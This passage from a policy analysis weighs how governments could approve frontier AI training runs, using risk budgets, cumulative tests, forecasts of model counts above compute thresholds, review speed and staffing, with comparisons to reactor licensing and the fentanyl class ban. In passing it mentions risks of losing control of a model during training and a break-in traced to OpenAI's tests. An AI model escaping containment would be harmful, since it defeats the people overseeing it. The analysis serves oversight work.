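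Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge it would not keep. They add that keeping the pledge with its exceptions would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim its marginal risk was small even when it was not. The same incentive remains under the new policy, though the extra approvals may weaken it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is less forgiving. He thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another enough to coordinate.

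### Whether refusing one model changes anything

The case for judging a model by its marginal risk is strongest when the harm comes from an ability that anyone can obtain. If four companies already sell models that help criminals break into computers, refusing a fifth company's similar model may protect nobody. The refusal also has a downside if the fifth company would have been the most careful.

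The argument that competitors will build equally capable models anyway is much weaker for accidents, because each developer adds its own risk. If five developers each run an independent 1% risk of losing control of a model during training, the chance of at least one loss of control is about 4.9%. Refusing one of them lowers it to about 3.9%, even if the other four go ahead. The break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, and equally capable models elsewhere did not make it any less harmful. A regulator should therefore not let a developer excuse weak containment by pointing to its competitors.

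Companies react to one another, but the defence also treats competitors' plans as fixed. thezvi argues that Anthropic's presence at the front leads others to race too. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If so, Anthropic's decisions would partly cause the competitor risk against which it measures its own. Williams and Freund also suggest that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act.

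Anthropic has since delayed pre-training by six weeks, although its rule about a significant lead did not require the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to ruin the company's position.

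A government, unlike a company, can refuse every developer in its territory. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, an American refusal might delay a dangerous ability by up to a year instead of preventing it. The delay would be worthwhile if people used it to improve their defences. Amodei wants binding rules for all frontier developers, including a power to block models that reach certain thresholds without better safety. He considers voluntary action by single companies insufficient, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

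### A shared risk budget

A regulator could limit the total risk from all developers and let each approved training run use part of that limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's dose limits for the public work similarly. If several factories expose the same neighbours to radiation, each must keep its share small enough for the total to stay within the limit.

A risk budget for AI would first need a limit on total risk over a set period, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that they meet it. AI companies mostly set their own acceptable level of risk.

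The regulator would then have to estimate how much each run uses. It can measure a dose of radiation, but it has no comparable way to tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. Suppose it approves 100 runs that it believes have a risk of 0.01% each, but there is a 10% chance that its method is badly wrong and the real figure is 1%. The total is then:

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 63%) ≈ 7%

Most of the risk that builds up across approvals comes from the possibility that the method is wrong. An even stricter official limit for each run would hardly help, so the regulator would do better to have independent teams use different methods.

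The regulator would also need a rule for dividing the risk budget. If it served applicants in order, developers would rush to apply first. If it gave them equal shares, a careful developer would gain nothing by using less than its share, unless it could then carry out more training runs. Under any rule, developers would gain by understating their risks. The regulator would also have to keep counting old models against the budget while they remained in use, and it could never recover the share taken up by models whose parameters people had downloaded.

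Because of these difficulties, a regulator might prefer to cap something it can count, such as the number of runs a year in a dangerous class or the total computing power used. A cap like this would be easier to enforce, but a careless run would count the same as a well-contained one unless the regulator also checked their precautions.

### Counting cumulative effects in each decision

The other remedy keeps individual decisions but would have the regulator compare total risk with a fixed limit in each one. The developer would estimate the total risk if the run went ahead, counting models already in use, runs already approved, and further runs that would qualify by the same reasoning.

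This test would need a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, a regulator that measured the allowed 0.2-point increase from the original 1%, rather than from the latest competing model, would have approved the first model and refused the second. The test would also need a register of approved runs, detailed enough about training methods, data and shared software to reveal a common flaw. Each developer has these details only for its own work, so the regulator would have to collect them in confidence and do part of the calculation itself.

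Waiting between runs would improve the estimates. Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A flaw that took two months to appear might be found in time under the longer wait, but could spread to the successor under the shorter one.

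A cumulative test can be unfair to late applicants. A small, well-contained run might fail because earlier, more dangerous ones had brought total risk close to the limit. The regulator could make room by withdrawing an older approval if the developer still controlled the model. If the total was above the limit and nobody could reduce it, every new run that added any risk would fail, and the test for single runs would in practice halt most of the field.

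## How many decisions there would be and how fast they must come

A cautious regulator might want to examine every frontier model separately. Whether it could do so depends on how many models developers build, how soon each developer needs an answer, and how many qualified people the regulator employs.

### The number of decisions

Approving the whole field at once takes one decision, plus a review whenever the approval expires. Deciding by capability class takes a handful. OpenAI's framework has three areas with two levels in each, which would mean six decisions. A regulator would have to add another whenever a model developed a dangerous ability that nobody had listed.

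A compute threshold could mean one decision or many. A government that bans every model above 10^26 FLOP decides once. If it instead requires individual approval for each model above the threshold, its workload depends on how many models exceed it.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It believes another 22 fell short but cannot rule them out. Only two of the 33 were estimated above 10^26 FLOP, and one of those estimates was speculative. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025.

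Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow. They projected the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to increase about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, are cumulative:

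| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

On the median forecasts, a regulator using the lower threshold would have about 32 new models to consider in 2026 and 48 in 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would delay this workload by only about two years. Kumar and Manning expect 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028, roughly as many as they expect above 10^26 by the end of 2026.

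The forecast has held up as far as anyone can check. Epoch AI counted 33 models by mid-2025, which is consistent with 32 to 64 by the end of that year. There is less evidence after that because companies rarely publish their training compute. In a table from July 2026, Epoch AI leaves training compute blank for most of that year's closed models, and the largest known run in its summary is still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the coming months. That fits the forecast, but it was only an expectation. The European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

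Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020–2023, and their intervals contained every actual count. This supports the method less than a test on new data would, because they had fitted it to data that included those years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. But both forecasts rely on the same database, so they could share its errors.

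Outsiders' estimates of a model's training compute can be too rough to show whether it needs approval. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. It labels the estimate "Likely", meaning the true figure could be ten times larger or smaller. The model scores 149.7 on Epoch's capabilities index, almost the same as GPT-5, whose estimated training compute is nearly seven times as large. A regulator would need developers' records to know how many models it would have to decide on, and a compute threshold might still exclude a model as capable as some above it.

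The workload would be steadier if the threshold moved with the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with intervals running from 6 to 35. But any threshold that rises with the best models would stop covering older abilities that may still be dangerous.

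All these figures probably understate the number of decisions about building. They cover only models that developers have made public, and Epoch AI counts a model together with the versions developers make by training it further. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one.

### Training runs that outsiders cannot count

Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. He thought international oversight could concentrate on five to ten companies. These figures suggest five to 20 decisions a year, fewer than many regulators handle in other industries.

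Developers now release models more often than that. Epoch AI's table lists six successive OpenAI models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about one every seven weeks. Each presumably needed some further training, though several may share one pre-training run.

The number of reinforcement learning runs is much less certain. OpenAI did not say in its August announcements how many runs it had besides the largest one. If eight developers each carried out ten runs a year that needed approval, a regulator would have to make 80 decisions a year, or 800 if each carried out 100 runs. These numbers are invented, but the real total could plausibly be near either 80 or 800, depending on what the law counts as a run.

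OpenAI may be able to document the safety of every such run, as its guidelines propose, because its reviewers already know its systems. Government inspectors would first have to learn each company's systems.

### Twenty months and seven weeks

The British decision on the Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor took about 20 months, from July 2024 to March 2026. According to the UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, the nuclear industry's trade body supplied further information in January and May 2025, and a public consultation ran from 6 October to 1 December. Officials had expected to hold a second consultation on the proposed decision but dropped it because they thought the evidence was already clear.

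AI models replace one another much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, which is shorter than the eight-week British public consultation alone. At that pace, the lead would change about a dozen times during one 20-month review.

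A regulator can work on several applications at once, so a slow procedure does not by itself limit how many it can finish. But it does increase the number of open cases:

open cases = new applications per year × years per decision

If the regulator received 15 applications a year and took 20 months to decide each one, it would have about 25 open cases at any time. If it took eight weeks, it would have two or three.

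The comparison with reactors is unfair in several ways. Nobody designed the British procedure for speed, and there was little need for it. World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reports that the final investment decision is not due until 2029 and that the reactor should run for at least 60 years. The design was also going through a separate technical assessment at the same time, which Nuclear Engineering International says had reached its last stage. The 20 months therefore probably delayed the project very little. One approval also covers every reactor of that design, including the three planned for Wylfa in Wales.

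A change of leader on an index is also a poor measure of how often a regulator needs to make a decision. The Decoder notes that the jumps between leaders have become smaller and faster. Many new leaders would raise no questions beyond those an existing class decision had already answered.

Even so, a class decision could come too late. In the six months to August 2026, OpenAI's models went from High to possibly Critical in cybersecurity. To decide about the Critical class by then, a government that needed 20 months would have had to begin by the end of 2024, well before any model had reached High. A slow procedure can work for class decisions only if officials start from forecasts rather than waiting for the first application.

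### When decisions on single drugs fell behind

American drug regulators could not keep up with new variants of fentanyl by banning them one at a time. Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid, and chemists can alter its molecule in many ways without removing its effect. For each variant, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had to gather evidence of abuse and danger and give at least 30 days' notice, even when it used its emergency powers. By then traffickers could have moved on to another variant. Prosecutors could also charge someone under a separate law on chemical analogues, but they had to prove in each case that the drug was substantially similar to a controlled one.

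In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, which it defined by listing five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. Any compound that differed from fentanyl in one or more of these ways became illegal, even if nobody had ever made it. Congress extended the order several times and made the ban permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act.

Critics, including some scientists, objected that a compound's structure does not determine its effect. Some of the untested compounds in the class may be harmless, and others may be useful as medicines, perhaps even as antidotes to an overdose. The ban makes it harder to find out which, because researchers need special registration to work with the most strictly controlled drugs. A person could also face severe penalties over a compound with no opioid effect.

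Supporters reply that people would keep dying while officials tested each variant. The 2025 law also simplified registration for some research, and officials can still exempt or reclassify a compound that turns out to be useful. This answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to become interested in a banned compound, get permission to study it and persuade the government to change its status.

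The case supports deciding by class when new members appear faster than anyone can examine them, but there are two important differences from AI.

A chemist can tell from a drawing whether a compound belongs to a given class, but nobody can classify a future model by its abilities in this way. The closest equivalent to chemical structure is training compute. A regulator can check either one in advance, though both are imperfect guides to harm.

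Delay would also have a different effect. Traffickers could sell a new fentanyl variant until the DEA acted or a prosecutor proved it was an analogue, so delay favoured them. Under a law that requires permission before training, the developer must wait for a decision. A slow AI regulator would therefore hold up harmless models and come under growing pressure to approve them quickly, though it would not necessarily let dangerous ones through.

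### Who would do the reviewing

Few people have the skills to examine frontier models, and the developers want to hire them too. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office said it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The UK's AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff. Both also have a lot of other work.

Examining a model closely takes a lot of labour. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. If every model needed as much, 15 models a year would require 30 people working full-time, and the 48 that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for 2028 would require 96. A government could possibly employ that many, but Apollo's team will begin with a single claim, so a full review would probably take more people.

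Money is a smaller obstacle. Each reactor application costs the British environment department about £750,000. At that rate, 48 reviews a year would cost about £36 million, far less than developers spend on training one leading model.

Compliance with even a much lighter duty appears incomplete. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 published summaries and about 20 more that the group believed were due. The count is preliminary and measures developers' compliance more than the Commission's capacity. But a regulator that had to approve each model would first need a complete list of them.

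Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could respond to the growing number of models by hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models, or by excluding some models. Both responses require someone to judge which models are less risky, though sorting models quickly takes less work than reviewing each one in full.

### Wrong decisions, broad and narrow

With a fixed number of experts, fewer decisions mean more time for each. In a year, a regulator with 30 reviewers could spend 60 person-months on each of six capability classes, or 7.5 on each of 48 models. Decisions about classes should be better informed, though each would apply to more models.

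Suppose there is a chance q that the regulator decides wrongly about the typical members of a class. Suppose also that a share h of the members are exceptions for which the opposite decision would be right. The expected share of models that get the wrong answer is:

q(1 − h) + (1 − q)h

If q is 5% and h is 10%, the result is 14%. Individual reviews would do better if they were wrong less than 14% of the time, and worse if haste made them wrong more often. The more the models in a class differ, the more errors individual reviews can make and still do better.

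The mistakes would be less evenly spread than the average suggests. With 15 models in the class, the regulator would usually be wrong about one or two of them, but it would have a 5% chance of being wrong about 13 or 14. If it had mistakenly approved the class, several companies might build dangerous models before anyone noticed. A mistaken refusal would leave everyone without the models, and the evidence that they were worth building might never appear. Critics of the fentanyl ban fear that evidence for untested medicines might likewise never appear.

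Mistakes in individual reviews are smaller but may be more frequent, because reviewers short of time rely on what the developer gives them. A regulator with dozens of open cases would often have as little time as Apollo had with Astra, and companies waiting to use expensive computing clusters would press for an answer.

A legal deadline does not remove the problem, because the law must also specify what happens when the regulator misses it. If developers may then go ahead, a backlog lets through models that nobody has examined, but if they must keep waiting, a large enough backlog halts frontier development without anyone having decided to do so.

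A government could instead copy the DEA's 2018 fentanyl order and temporarily ban a newly recognised class of models while officials study it. This would work best for abilities that nobody expected. But Congress kept extending the fentanyl order for five years before making it permanent, so developers would have reason to doubt that a temporary ban on their models would end on time.
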